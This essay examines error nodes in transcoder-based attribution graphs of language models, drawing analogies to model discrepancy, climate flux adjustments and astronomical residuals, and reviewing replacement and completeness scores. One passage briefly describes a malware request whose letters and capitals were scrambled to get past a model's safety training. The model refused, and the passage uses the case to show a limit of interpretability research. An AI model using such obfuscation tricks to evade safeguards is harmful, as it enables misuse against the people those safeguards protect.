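Richard Wilkinson's lecture slides, *Uncertainty quantification*, describe this as an appealing but flawed idea, and illustrate the flaw with a very simple machine. The simulation assumes that the machine's output is $\theta x$, where $x$ is the effort put in and $\theta$ its efficiency. The true output is lower because of friction:

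$$g(x) = \frac{\theta x}{1 + x/20}, \qquad \theta = 0.65$$

A straight line through the origin, fitted to exact measurements spread evenly between $x = 0$ and $x = 4$, has a slope of about 0.57. The line fits those measurements fairly well, but 0.57 is the wrong value for the efficiency. At $x = 10$ the line predicts 5.7, while the true output is 4.3.

Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan studied this machine in 2014, in work that O'Hagan's slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) summarize. With a discrepancy term, they could predict well within the range of the data, but they couldn't recover the true efficiency or extrapolate reliably unless they also put in real prior knowledge about the discrepancy. Every value of $\theta$ has some curve $d$ that makes up the difference, so the data can't distinguish an efficiency of 0.57 with a small discrepancy from one of 0.65 with a larger one.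 An engineer who knew that friction wastes almost no work at low effort could determine the efficiency, because it would have to equal the slope near zero. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) cites other examples in which the method gives unreasonable parameter values, although its predictions of the physical system are more robust.

*Discussion*, a page in the documentation of the statistical software package mogp-emulator, explains that a discrepancy has no "true" value and is best regarded as a modelling tool. An error vector is better defined, because anyone with the model and the transcoder can compute it exactly. But the split between features and error is ambiguous in the same way, because the two add up to the correct total however good or bad the transcoder is. Unlike an error vector, a discrepancy function also gives a prediction, with an uncertainty,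 for conditions that nobody has measured.

### Flux adjustments

Climate modellers once used a correction that works much like an error vector. They built separate models of the atmosphere and the ocean and tested each with observed conditions at the surface where the two meet. Each did reasonably well by itself, but when modellers coupled them, small errors in the exchange of heat and water made the simulated climate drift to an unrealistic state.

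Sausen, Barthel and Hasselmann (1988), in *Coupled ocean-atmosphere models with flux correction*, proposed adding constants to the exchange. Let $F(\Phi, \Psi)$ be the flux from ocean to atmosphere when the atmosphere is in state $\Phi$ and the ocean in state $\Psi$. With $u$ for the state that each model reaches alone and $m$ for the observed state, the corrections are

$$\Delta F_A = F(\Phi_u, \Psi_m) - F(\Phi_u, \Psi_u), \qquad \Delta F_O = F(\Phi_m, \Psi_u) - F(\Phi_u, \Psi_u)$$

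In a coupled climate model, a flux adjustment is the flux a component received when its partner was real minus the flux it would receive from the simulated partner. Modellers compute the adjustments for a reference climate and keep the same values when they change conditions, for example by adding carbon dioxide. According to the American Meteorological Society's *Flux adjustment*, the values usually vary with location and season. Error vectors similarly vary with layer and token position.

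Sausen and colleagues tested the method on a toy climate with one temperature for the air and one for the sea, 286 and 288 kelvin. They made an approximate model whose coefficients for heat loss were about 1% and 2% too low. When coupled, it drifted nearly 10 degrees too warm. They then reduced the air's heat loss by 2% in both models, as a greenhouse gas might. In the true model the air warmed by 9.08 degrees, because the sea ice melted and the sea absorbed more sunlight. The approximate model warmed by only 3.53 degrees, because its ice had already melted during the drift. With corrections of 2.0 and 1.2 watts per square metre, it started from the correct temperatures and warmed by 9.18 degrees, about 1% more than the true model.

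This is a good argument for adding error vectors back. A nonlinear system's response depends on its starting state, and a replacement model whose errors have compounded over many layers starts from the wrong state. But the toy model had the right equations and slightly wrong coefficients, so its success doesn't show what happens when a process is missing.

In 2001, the *Working Group I* report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called flux adjustments non-physical because they correspond to no process in the climate system. They were often as large as the annual mean fluxes themselves. The report warned that they disguise systematic errors and may distort a model's response to greenhouse gases. It cited work by Marotzke and Stone showing that correcting the surface climate does not necessarily correct the processes that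 control the response. Still, an adjusted model with realistic sea ice may estimate the effect of melting better than an unadjusted model with too little ice. Adjusted and unadjusted versions of a model did respond differently, but nobody could tell whether the adjustment or the underlying error caused the difference.

Modellers disagreed about whether to use flux adjustments in the meantime. In *Adjusting to Policy Expectations in Climate Change Modeling*, Shackley, Risbey and colleagues (1999) relied largely on 19 climate modellers' answers to a 1995 survey. They distinguished "pragmatists", who were willing to use the adjustments, from "purists", who were not, and traced the difference to unspoken standards for what makes a model adequate. They also asked whether modellers had tested the method's assumption of linearity. The equivalent question about error vectors is whether they stay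 correct when researchers change the features.

Better models eventually made most of the dispute over flux adjustments unnecessary. About half the coupled models in the IPCC's 2001 assessment did without them, and more modelling centres had moved away from them by the 2007 report, though some leading models still used them (IPCC 2007). The 2001 report linked the improvement to more realistic simulation of how heat moves through the atmosphere and ocean. Some critics, however, argued that modellers had merely hidden the adjustment by tuning other parameters.

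Climate modelers still use flux adjustments as a diagnostic tool. Sausen and colleagues pointed out that a map of the corrections shows where the component models are inconsistent. Nearly thirty years later, Wittenberg, Vecchi and colleagues used flux-adjusted runs to study the causes of a model's biases (*Tropical Pacific Climate and ENSO*, 2017).

### Residuals in celestial mechanics

In astronomy, residuals, the mismatches between calculation and observation, have led to major discoveries. George Smith argues in *Closing the Loop* that astronomers after Newton took his theory of gravity as exact for the time being. They asked what physical detail their calculation had left out, rather than treating each residual as evidence against the theory. Once they found a missing detail, they added it to the calculation and looked for the next residual, which was usually smaller.

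By the mid-1840s the planet Uranus was about 120 arcseconds from its calculated position, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. Jupiter and Saturn have larger effects on Uranus than this, so astronomers had to subtract them to see the pattern. Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams independently worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune. Both men had proposed a planet that was too heavy and an orbit that was too elongated, so the residual had not fully determined its source. Smith requires a proposed source to have other effects that astronomers can check. Neptune met this requirement because it was visible and also disturbed Saturn.

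Leverrier tried the same approach on Mercury. The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 he announced that it moved faster than Newton's theory implied. Simon Newcomb later put the observed motion, corrected for the wobble of the Earth's axis, at 575.1 arcseconds a century and the calculated motion at 531.7. Some astronomers proposed a small planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody could confirm it. Newcomb needed accurate tables anyway, so he added a correction proportional to each planet's average speed around the Sun, with the constant chosen to fit Mercury. This amounted to changing the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to 2.0000001612. In 1903 Ernest Brown found that the Moon's motion ruled out a change that large. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915, with no constant fitted to Mercury.

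Modern values show how badly Newcomb's correction carried over to the other planets (all in arcseconds a century):

| Planet | Gap between observation and Newtonian theory | Newcomb's correction | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.11 | 43.37 | 42.98 |
| Venus | 8.4 | 16.98 | 8.61 |
| Earth | 5.0 | 10.45 | 3.84 |
| Mars | 1.36 | 5.55 | 1.35 |

His figures for Venus, Earth and Mars were all within the uncertainties of his time, so he could not have detected the mistake from the data he had.

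A fitted term sometimes turns out to have a physical source. Brown's theory of the Moon, completed in 1919, had more than 1,400 terms derived from gravity and one, the "Great Empirical term", that he added only to match observation. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones found the same pattern as the Moon's in the residuals of Mercury and the Sun, scaled down in proportion to how fast each moves. He concluded that the Earth's rotation fluctuates, which had made astronomers' clocks unreliable. Other residuals have disappeared on closer inspection. Unexplained deviations of Uranus had encouraged a search for another planet until 1993, when Myles Standish recalculated the orbit with a better mass for Neptune and the deviations vanished.

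### What an error node most resembles

An error node is constructed most like a flux adjustment. Both are constants that researchers compute afterward, by subtraction, to make a simplified system reproduce a known state. Neither bounds the error in the system's response to a change. The main difference is that researchers recompute the error vectors for every prompt, whereas climate modellers kept one set of adjustments through a simulation of a century or more. Each error vector therefore needs to hold under fewer conditions, but there is also no evidence that it works beyond the prompt it was computed for.

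An error node can still be evidence of something undiscovered, as the residuals in Uranus's orbit were, but the evidence is weaker. Newton's theory specified the conditions under which a calculated orbit would be exactly right, so a systematic gap between the calculated and observed orbits had to mean that the calculation left something out, unless the theory itself was wrong. Smith contrasts this with curve-fitting, where a gap can just as well come from the choice of curve. Transcoders are fitted curves in this sense. A large error over the token "Jordan" might mean that the dictionary lacks a feature for some information the model uses about the man, or that the model's computation there doesn't break down into sparse features at all.

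Smith's demand for further effects suggests how to tell the difference. Suppose researchers add a feature that reduces the error over "Jordan". If the feature also reduces errors on prompts not used to train it, and suppressing it in the original model changes the answers as the graph implies, it is something like Neptune. If it only reduces the error on the prompts used to fit it, it is closer to Newcomb's correction.

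## How much of a graph's influence passes through error nodes

A replacement model counts as a controlled idealization only if researchers can measure the residue's effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure it by tracing the output back through the attribution graph and calculating how much of it starts at error nodes. They summarize the result with a replacement score and a completeness score, which several later studies also report.

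### From edges to influence

An edge measures only the direct effect of one node on another. An error node in an early layer can also affect the output through features in later layers, so its total effect is a sum over many paths.

The calculation starts by converting edge weights into shares. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target:

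$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

In the earlier example of a basketball feature, the shares are 64% for the Michael Jordan features, 12% for the embeddings and 24% for the two error nodes. The published pruning code takes the absolute values of edges, but a variant of the method sets negative edges to zero instead.

Shares multiply along a path. If a feature supplies 70% of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 80% of a logit's input, then 56% of the logit's input comes from the earlier feature by that route. The matrix $\hat{A}^2$ contains the strengths of all paths with two edges, $\hat{A}^3$ those with three, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix:

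$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because no path can loop. The entry $B_{t,s}$ is the influence of node $s$ on node $t$ over all paths. If a graph has several candidate next tokens, the method averages the influence on them, weighting each token by the probability the model gives it.

### The replacement and completeness scores

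Since every path back from the output ends at an embedding or an error, the influences of these nodes on the logit add up to 1. The replacement score is the part that comes from the embeddings:

$$R = \sum_{e} B_{t,e}$$

where $t$ is the logit and $e$ runs over the embedding nodes. A path counts towards $R$ only if it runs from the prompt to the output without starting at an error anywhere.

The completeness score $C$ gives partial credit. Zhuo and colleagues set out the definition in full. For each node $v$ that has incoming edges, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that comes from embeddings and features. Completeness is the weighted average

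$$C = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}$$

in which $w_v$ is the node's influence on the logit, and the logit itself has a weight of 1. The average covers the features and the logit. It leaves out embedding and error nodes, which have no inputs to explain.

An invented chain illustrates the difference between the scores. Suppose the token "Jordan" supplies 0.9 of the input to a Michael Jordan feature. That feature supplies 0.7 of the input to a basketball feature, which supplies 0.8 of the input to the "basketball" logit. Error nodes supply the rest at each step. The replacement score is then $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.504$, so almost half of the influence on the answer comes from errors. For completeness, the calculation needs these values:

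| Node | Share of input not from errors | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan feature | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Basketball feature | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| "basketball" logit | 0.8 | 1.00 |

The weighted average is $1.864 / 2.36 = 0.79$, but it depends on which nodes are included. A program that also included the token and the errors, and treated them as fully explained because no error feeds into them, would give the same chain a score of 0.85. Completeness scores from programs with different conventions are therefore not comparable.

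The two scores are also linked by a simple formula, which follows from the definitions. Let $L$ be the average number of edges on a path from the logit back to a token or an error, with stronger paths counting for more. This equals the sum of the weights, 2.36 in the example, and

$$1 - C = \frac{1 - R}{L}$$

Completeness thus spreads the error nodes' total influence over the length of the paths. A graph with long paths can have a high completeness score even when most of the influence on its output comes from error nodes.

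### Why longer paths lower the replacement score

If errors supply the same share of every node's input along a single chain, completeness is the same at any length. The replacement score falls with every step:

| Edges from token to output | Errors supply 10% at each node | Errors supply 20% at each node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

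One of the comparisons in *Circuit Tracing* fits this pattern well. The prompt is "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of 10 million features, the graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With per-layer transcoders (PLTs) that had 10 million features in total, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. In both graphs, errors supplied about a fifth of a typical node's input. By the formula above, the average path had about 1.9 edges with the CLT and 2.9 with the PLTs. This difference in path length accounts for nearly all of the difference in replacement score.

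On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. With PLTs, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a path of length 7 in which every feature was a Copenhagen feature that activated the next. The CLT replaced all of them with features in the first layer. Long chains are also easier to break, because if the dictionary lacks the Copenhagen feature at one layer, an error node takes its place and nobody can trace the path further back.

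The replacement score therefore depends partly on how many steps a dictionary divides the computation into. This complicates the case for CLTs, because a CLT can shorten a path that takes several steps in the original model. The graph would then score higher but describe the mechanism less accurately.

### Reported scores

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library for training CLTs and report results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The CLTs for both models left about 25% of the variance unexplained. Replacement scores were around 0.8 and completeness scores around 0.95. An example graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' had a replacement score of 0.77.

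Zhuo and colleagues tested their best CLT for Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts that the model completed correctly but with some uncertainty, and whose next word was rare and absent from the prompt. The size of the error depends greatly on the measure. The CLT left 27% of the variance unexplained. Its graphs had an average completeness score of 0.902, so errors supplied about 10% of a typical node's input, and an average replacement score of 0.617, so errors accounted for 38% of the influence on the output. The 38% is the best starting point for judging how far to trust an explanation of the output.

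Replacement scores tend to be lower for larger models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports median scores for nine openly available sets of per-layer transcoders, each tested on up to 200 short prompts. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the median was 0.62 at 1 billion parameters, 0.56 at 4 billion, 0.50 at 12 billion and 0.49 at 27 billion. For Qwen 3, it fell from 0.60 at 1.7 billion to 0.40 at 14 billion, so errors accounted for 60% of the influence in a typical graph of the 14-billion-parameter model. Larger models usually have more layers, which could lengthen the paths through the graph. But the transcoders for the smallest Qwen model come from a different group than those for the larger ones, so differences in training may also contribute.

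The studies used different models, prompts and dictionary sizes, so scores of 0.8 for GPT-2 and 0.6 for Qwen3-8B can't tell us which CLT is better. An average can also hide prompts on which the method fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware that the model refused, even though the user had scrambled the letters and capitals to get past its safety training. In the graph, almost all the nodes above the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features related to refusal came from. They suggest that the text was too unlike the CLT's training data. This seriously limits the use of attribution graphs to study attacks on models, since attackers often write unusual text on purpose.

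### The effect of pruning

The scores above mostly describe complete graphs, which are too large to read. The pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that carry 80% of the influence, then prunes the edges in a similar way with a threshold of 98%. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand. On typical prompts, pruning leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

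Longer texts give larger graphs. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) built a graph for a 14-turn conversation, using features that describe a whole turn instead of a single token. The graph still had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. The standard pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, from which they picked out a readable subgraph by hand.

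The completeness of a pruned graph takes the removed nodes into account by treating them as errors. For a prompt that asks the model to complete the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

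At the default setting, 30% of a typical node's input comes from sources the reader can't see or can't interpret. Researchers can recover some of this by restoring pruned features and examining them, but there is nothing more to examine in an error node.

Nobody has a comparable score for the simplified diagrams that appear in papers. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't calculate one because these diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts of the graph, such as features indicating that a prompt is about arithmetic. They leave it to later work to find a principled way to measure what the diagrams lose.

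Researchers can also get a small graph by training a sparser transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues compared this with pruning on GPT-2 and found that a mixture of the two worked best. They recommend training a transcoder with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. A very sparse transcoder leaves more of the computation in error nodes, and pruning can't recover it.

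### When size and influence come apart

Reconstruction error is a natural thing to minimize, and for a given type of transcoder Lindsey and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with the replacement score. The relationship differs between types, however. The four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B are an example:

| Type of CLT | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
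|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

The TopK types keep only the most strongly active features. Per-Layer TopK keeps the same number in every layer, while Cross-Layer TopK selects from all layers together and can use more features where reconstruction is hard. BatchTopK applies one limit on the number of active features across many tokens during training and then uses fixed thresholds. The fourth CLT uses JumpReLU, as the original method does.

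The JumpReLU transcoder has the worst reconstruction of the four but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes. It scores only about 0.01 higher than the two transcoders below it, and Zhuo and colleagues give no error bars, so the exact ranking may not mean much. But its reconstruction error is clearly higher, and this did not lower its score.

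An error's size and influence can differ because reconstruction error also counts mistakes in directions that have little effect on later features. Unexplained variance is a ratio of squared lengths, so it understates the relative length of the errors. When it is 27%, a typical error vector is about half as long as the part of the MLP output that varies from token to token.

Skip connections produced a larger gap between reconstruction error and replacement score. A skip transcoder adds a linear route from the MLP block's input to its output, alongside the sparse features. On GPT-2, this reduced reconstruction error at the same sparsity but did not improve the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues think that the linear route passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the linear route gets right lowers reconstruction error, but only the part that started in features raises the replacement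 score.

They also trained a skip transcoder further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. Unexplained variance hardly changed, from 22.6% to 23%, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705. Without error correction, the replacement model now matched the original's predictions better, but its graphs relied slightly more on error nodes.

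Draye and colleagues tried training transcoders directly on the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy. Even if this training worked, it would reward shorter paths as well as smaller errors.

### Errors that cancel

Taking absolute values makes the scores easy to compute and keeps every share between 0 and 1, but it removes the signs that show which contributions cancel. Suppose features contribute +4 to a node, one error node contributes +3, and another contributes −3. The errors cancel, so the node's pre-activation is the same as if only the features had contributed. With absolute values, however, the errors total 6 out of 10, so their share is 60%.

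Cancellation among features has the opposite effect, making the unsigned share understate the error node's influence. If features contribute +5 and −5 and an error node contributes +2, the error accounts for the whole pre-activation of 2, but its unsigned share is only 2 out of 12, or 17%. Setting negative edges to zero would raise that share only to 2 out of 7, or 29%, and would remove inhibition from the calculation.

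The score counts features and errors differently. Each active feature has its own node, but everything the dictionary misses at one layer and token position goes into a single error vector. If a dictionary lacks two features whose effects on some target are +3 and −3, the effects cancel inside the error vector and add nothing to its influence. If the dictionary had those features, they would add 6 to the influence of features. A dictionary with more active features could therefore score better even if the net contribution of its errors stayed the same. This may partly explain JumpReLU's good result.

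Pruned graphs have the same problem. When Lindsey and colleagues remove a feature, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. A removed feature with an effect of +3 can therefore cancel an error of −3, so that neither counts toward the score.

Researchers could keep the signs by dividing each edge by the target's actual pre-activation. In the example with errors of +3 and −3, the errors' combined share would then be 0, which is correct because they cancel. The shares still add up to 1, but individual shares can be very large when large contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of +10 and −9 leave a pre-activation of 1, so their shares are 10 and −9, and multiplying such shares along a path can produce enormous numbers. It would still be useful to publish signed totals for the errors alongside the existing scores,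 because readers can't tell from an unsigned score whether the errors raised or lowered the output, or by how much.

There is some evidence that unsigned influence tracks real effects. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on the original model. A feature's influence on the output predicted the change in the model's predictions better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. Between pairs of features, influence and measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72.

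These experiments removed features, though, and influence scores that are accurate for features may not be accurate for error nodes. The direct test is to remove the errors themselves, as Marks and colleagues did in their earlier autoencoder circuits. Attribution graphs therefore only partly meet the first condition for a controlled idealization. Researchers can calculate the errors' share of influence for any prompt, but that share doesn't measure how much the errors changed the output.

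### Graphs without errors

Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs in which the nodes are the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. Such a graph can easily get a perfect replacement score of 1.0, because including every neuron reproduces each MLP block exactly and leaves no error. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, that means including about 348,000 neurons for every token of the prompt.

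For a fairer comparison, they kept only the most active neurons and treated the rest as error. At 10 to 100 active units per token, the resulting graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs made with Gemma Scope, Google's set of transcoders for the same model, but not lower than graphs made with TopK transcoders. So training a good transcoder can reduce the influence of errors in graphs small enough to read, but using a transcoder doesn't guarantee this.

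Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the full MLP blocks with their most active neurons and trained one linear map per layer to correct the output. The resulting model had much higher reconstruction error than a transcoder replacement model, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

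In one test of how interpretable neurons are, a language model saw ten text excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range of activations. The graph with a score of 1.0 includes all the weak activations, so it replaces the error nodes with hundreds of thousands of nodes that are often just as hard to interpret.

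## What the errors contain and whether larger dictionaries remove them

In a Galilean idealization, researchers can reduce the residue by known steps. For a replacement model, the obvious step is to train a larger dictionary, and whether this works depends on what the error vectors contain. If they consist of concepts the dictionary hasn't learned yet, more features should capture them, but if they contain something sparse features can't express, the error will eventually stop shrinking even as researchers add features.

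Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and some of it may not carry over to transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder has to reproduce a computation, so its error can also include mistakes in that computation. Researchers also often train SAEs on the residual stream, which contains everything the earlier layers have written, whereas an error node in an attribution graph covers the output of only one MLP block.

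### Four possible contents

In the earlier example of the error node over the token "Jordan", the simplest possibility is that the dictionary lacks a feature for something the model represents there, such as Jordan's brief baseball career. A large enough dictionary should include that feature. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites work by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic showing that SAEs learn concepts such as cities and chemical elements in a predictable order that depends on how often they occur. A rare concept might therefore need a huge dictionary, but including it would remove its share of the error.

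The model may also represent some things in a form that doesn't suit a sparse dictionary. A dictionary limited to a few dozen active features at a time cannot capture a signal spread thinly over hundreds of directions, however large the dictionary is. Other representations are curved, such as the rough circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. A dictionary can only approximate a circle with many directions that each cover a short arc, and adding features improves the approximation slowly.

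A third possibility is cross-layer superposition, in which the model builds a feature over several layers. An SAE at an intermediate layer then receives an unfinished feature that may match nothing in its dictionary. A dictionary that spans layers would fix this. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) partly span layers, because each feature can write to many layers but reads from only one.

Finally, the dictionary may create errors by activating the right feature too weakly or activating the wrong one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in a mathematical analysis that standard SAEs shrink some of the true features behind their input and lose others, unless those features are extremely sparse. They propose a reweighted SAE that recovers the features better. If this happens at the token "Jordan", part of the error is a Michael Jordan feature that the dictionary already has. Better training might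 fix that, but adding features might not.

### Errors have real effects

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors behave like random noise. In GPT-2 small, he replaced residual stream vectors with their SAE reconstructions or with random vectors at the same distance from the original. Over two million tokens, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The gap remained when he replaced the vector at a single token, so it did not come from errors compounding across tokens.

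Two follow-up studies suggest a less alarming reading. According to Engels and colleagues, they found that the gap disappears when researchers move the comparison vector along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. Language models are apparently insensitive to most random directions but sensitive to the directions in which real activations differ. SAE errors therefore disturb the model about as much as a real change of the same size. This fits the idea that the errors contain missing features, but an error from a feature that fires too weakly would also point in a real direction, so the comparison can't distinguish the two causes.

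Marks and colleagues measured what errors contribute to one task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, in Pythia-70M and in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their score, faithfulness, compares a circuit $C$ with the full model $M$:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form. The value $m(C)$ is computed with every node outside the circuit $C$ replaced by its average over the dataset (mean ablation), and $m(\emptyset)$ with every node replaced this way. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

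Circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma explained most of the performance, but they included error nodes. Without the residual stream errors, performance stayed well below that of the full model, even in circuits with many more features. Ablating a few features while leaving all the errors in place also eliminated the model's ability to do the task. The errors were therefore necessary but not sufficient, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, concludes that the interpretable part of such a circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder.

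Ablating only the attention and MLP errors, which had a milder effect, is the closer parallel to attribution graphs. Marks and colleagues also noticed that errors accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs. They report this as a general impression, without numbers, but it suggests that improving a dictionary can reduce the errors' influence as well as their size.

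### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues tried to separate the possible contents. They assume that an activation $x$ is a sum of sparse features and a dense remainder $d(x)$, and that an SAE with $m$ features learns imperfect versions of the $m$ most common ones. The error is then

$$x - \hat{x} = d(x) + \sum_{i \le m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right) + \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i$$

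where $y_i$ is the direction of a true feature, $w_i$ its activation, and the hats mark the SAE's versions. The first term is structure that isn't sparse, the middle sum is error that the dictionary introduces, and the last sum is the features it hasn't learned.

They estimated these terms by fitting the best linear map from the activation to the error vector. A linear map can pick out an unlearned feature if its direction is nearly separate from those of the learned ones. It should predict introduced error poorly, because that error depends on the SAE's nonlinear choice of which features to activate. They used about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the maps on 150,000 and testing them on the rest. The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, typically about half.

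As the SAEs grew, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active features per token was held fixed, and fell somewhat in other layers. Engels and colleagues therefore think that the linear part contains most of the unlearned features and that the nonlinear part is largely error the SAE introduces.

Some of their checks support this only weakly. They trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The new SAE left 54% of the variance unexplained on the linear part and 59% on the nonlinear part, and the linear part's features were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear part consisted mostly of unlearned sparse features, one might expect an SAE to explain more than 46% of its variance.

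They also tested the method on artificial activations built from SAE features, adding known amounts of noise. The estimate of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it may depend on how real features are arranged.

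Engels and colleagues also tested a better encoder. They kept the dictionary fixed and used a search algorithm to choose the active features for each input. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If the nonlinear error came mainly from choosing the wrong activations, the search should have reduced it more. Wrong feature directions or dense structure remain possible explanations. Each part of the error harmed predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part also affects the model's behaviour.

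For someone reading a single graph, their most useful finding may be that large SAEs have high error on the same tokens as small ones. Average error over a dataset can therefore fall while the worst error nodes stay nearly as large. If transcoders behave the same way, a somewhat larger dictionary probably won't remove a large error over "Jordan".

In transcoders, the closest counterpart to the linearly predictable error is the part of the error that a skip connection absorbs. In the GPT-2 experiments, adding a skip connection did not raise the replacement score. A linear map can predict part of an error without identifying the features that caused it.

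### An experiment on one grammatical circuit

In June 2025, participants in AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, reported that they had tried to work out what the error nodes in one circuit compute. They studied how Gemma 2 2B handles sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". In the circuit that Marks and colleagues had published for this task, important error nodes formed a long chain at the last word before that verb, leading up to a feature for plural subjects at layer 18. The team suspected cross-layer superposition, with the errors as intermediate steps in computing that feature.

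Faithfulness has $m(M) - m(\emptyset)$ in its denominator, so it becomes erratic when the model barely prefers either verb form. The team therefore first narrowed the 50,538 prompts to the 16,433 on which the model was confident. This lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

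In the main experiment, which used the whole model, the team mean-ablated the residual stream errors at the last word in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness fell from 1 to 0.13. They then restored selected features to their values before the ablation. Restoring the plural-subject feature alone did not fully recover faithfulness, as it should have if the errors served only to compute that feature. Restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to roughly 0.8, while restoring features at layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

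Much of the errors' effect on the verb therefore passed through a few dozen features that the dictionary already had. This helps explain the last steps of the computation, but it is weaker evidence about what the errors contain, because restoring features late enough in a network will repair the output after almost any damage upstream. In the extreme case, restoring the logits themselves would give a perfect score.

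The team discussed two explanations. The errors might contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. The team found this odd because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss features for something as common as subject-verb agreement. Alternatively, the errors might contain remnants of an older mechanism that the model largely replaced during training. The large effect of ablation counts against this, because a leftover mechanism should matter less. Ablation is an imperfect measure, since other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a missing one.

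A commenter also suggested that, without the errors, the later layers may fail simply because they receive vectors unlike any in their training. The errors would then keep the activations within the range seen in training without containing any missing features. The commenter proposed splitting the errors into linear and nonlinear parts, as Engels and colleagues had done, to see which part caused the effect.

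A team member replied that the errors also carry information about the particular sentence. When the team inserted the error from a sentence with a singular subject into the matching sentence with a plural subject, or the reverse, the model shifted towards the verb form that fit the error's original sentence. An error that only kept activations within range would not do this. The commenter agreed that this weakened the objection but thought the errors might do both.

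Another of the team's results supports such a mixture. When they removed the errors from a few neighbouring layers at a time, setting them to zero hurt performance more than setting them to their average. The average error is the same for every sentence, so it contains no information about whether a particular subject is singular or plural. Using it still preserved some of the performance, either by keeping activations within range or by supplying information that all the sentences share.

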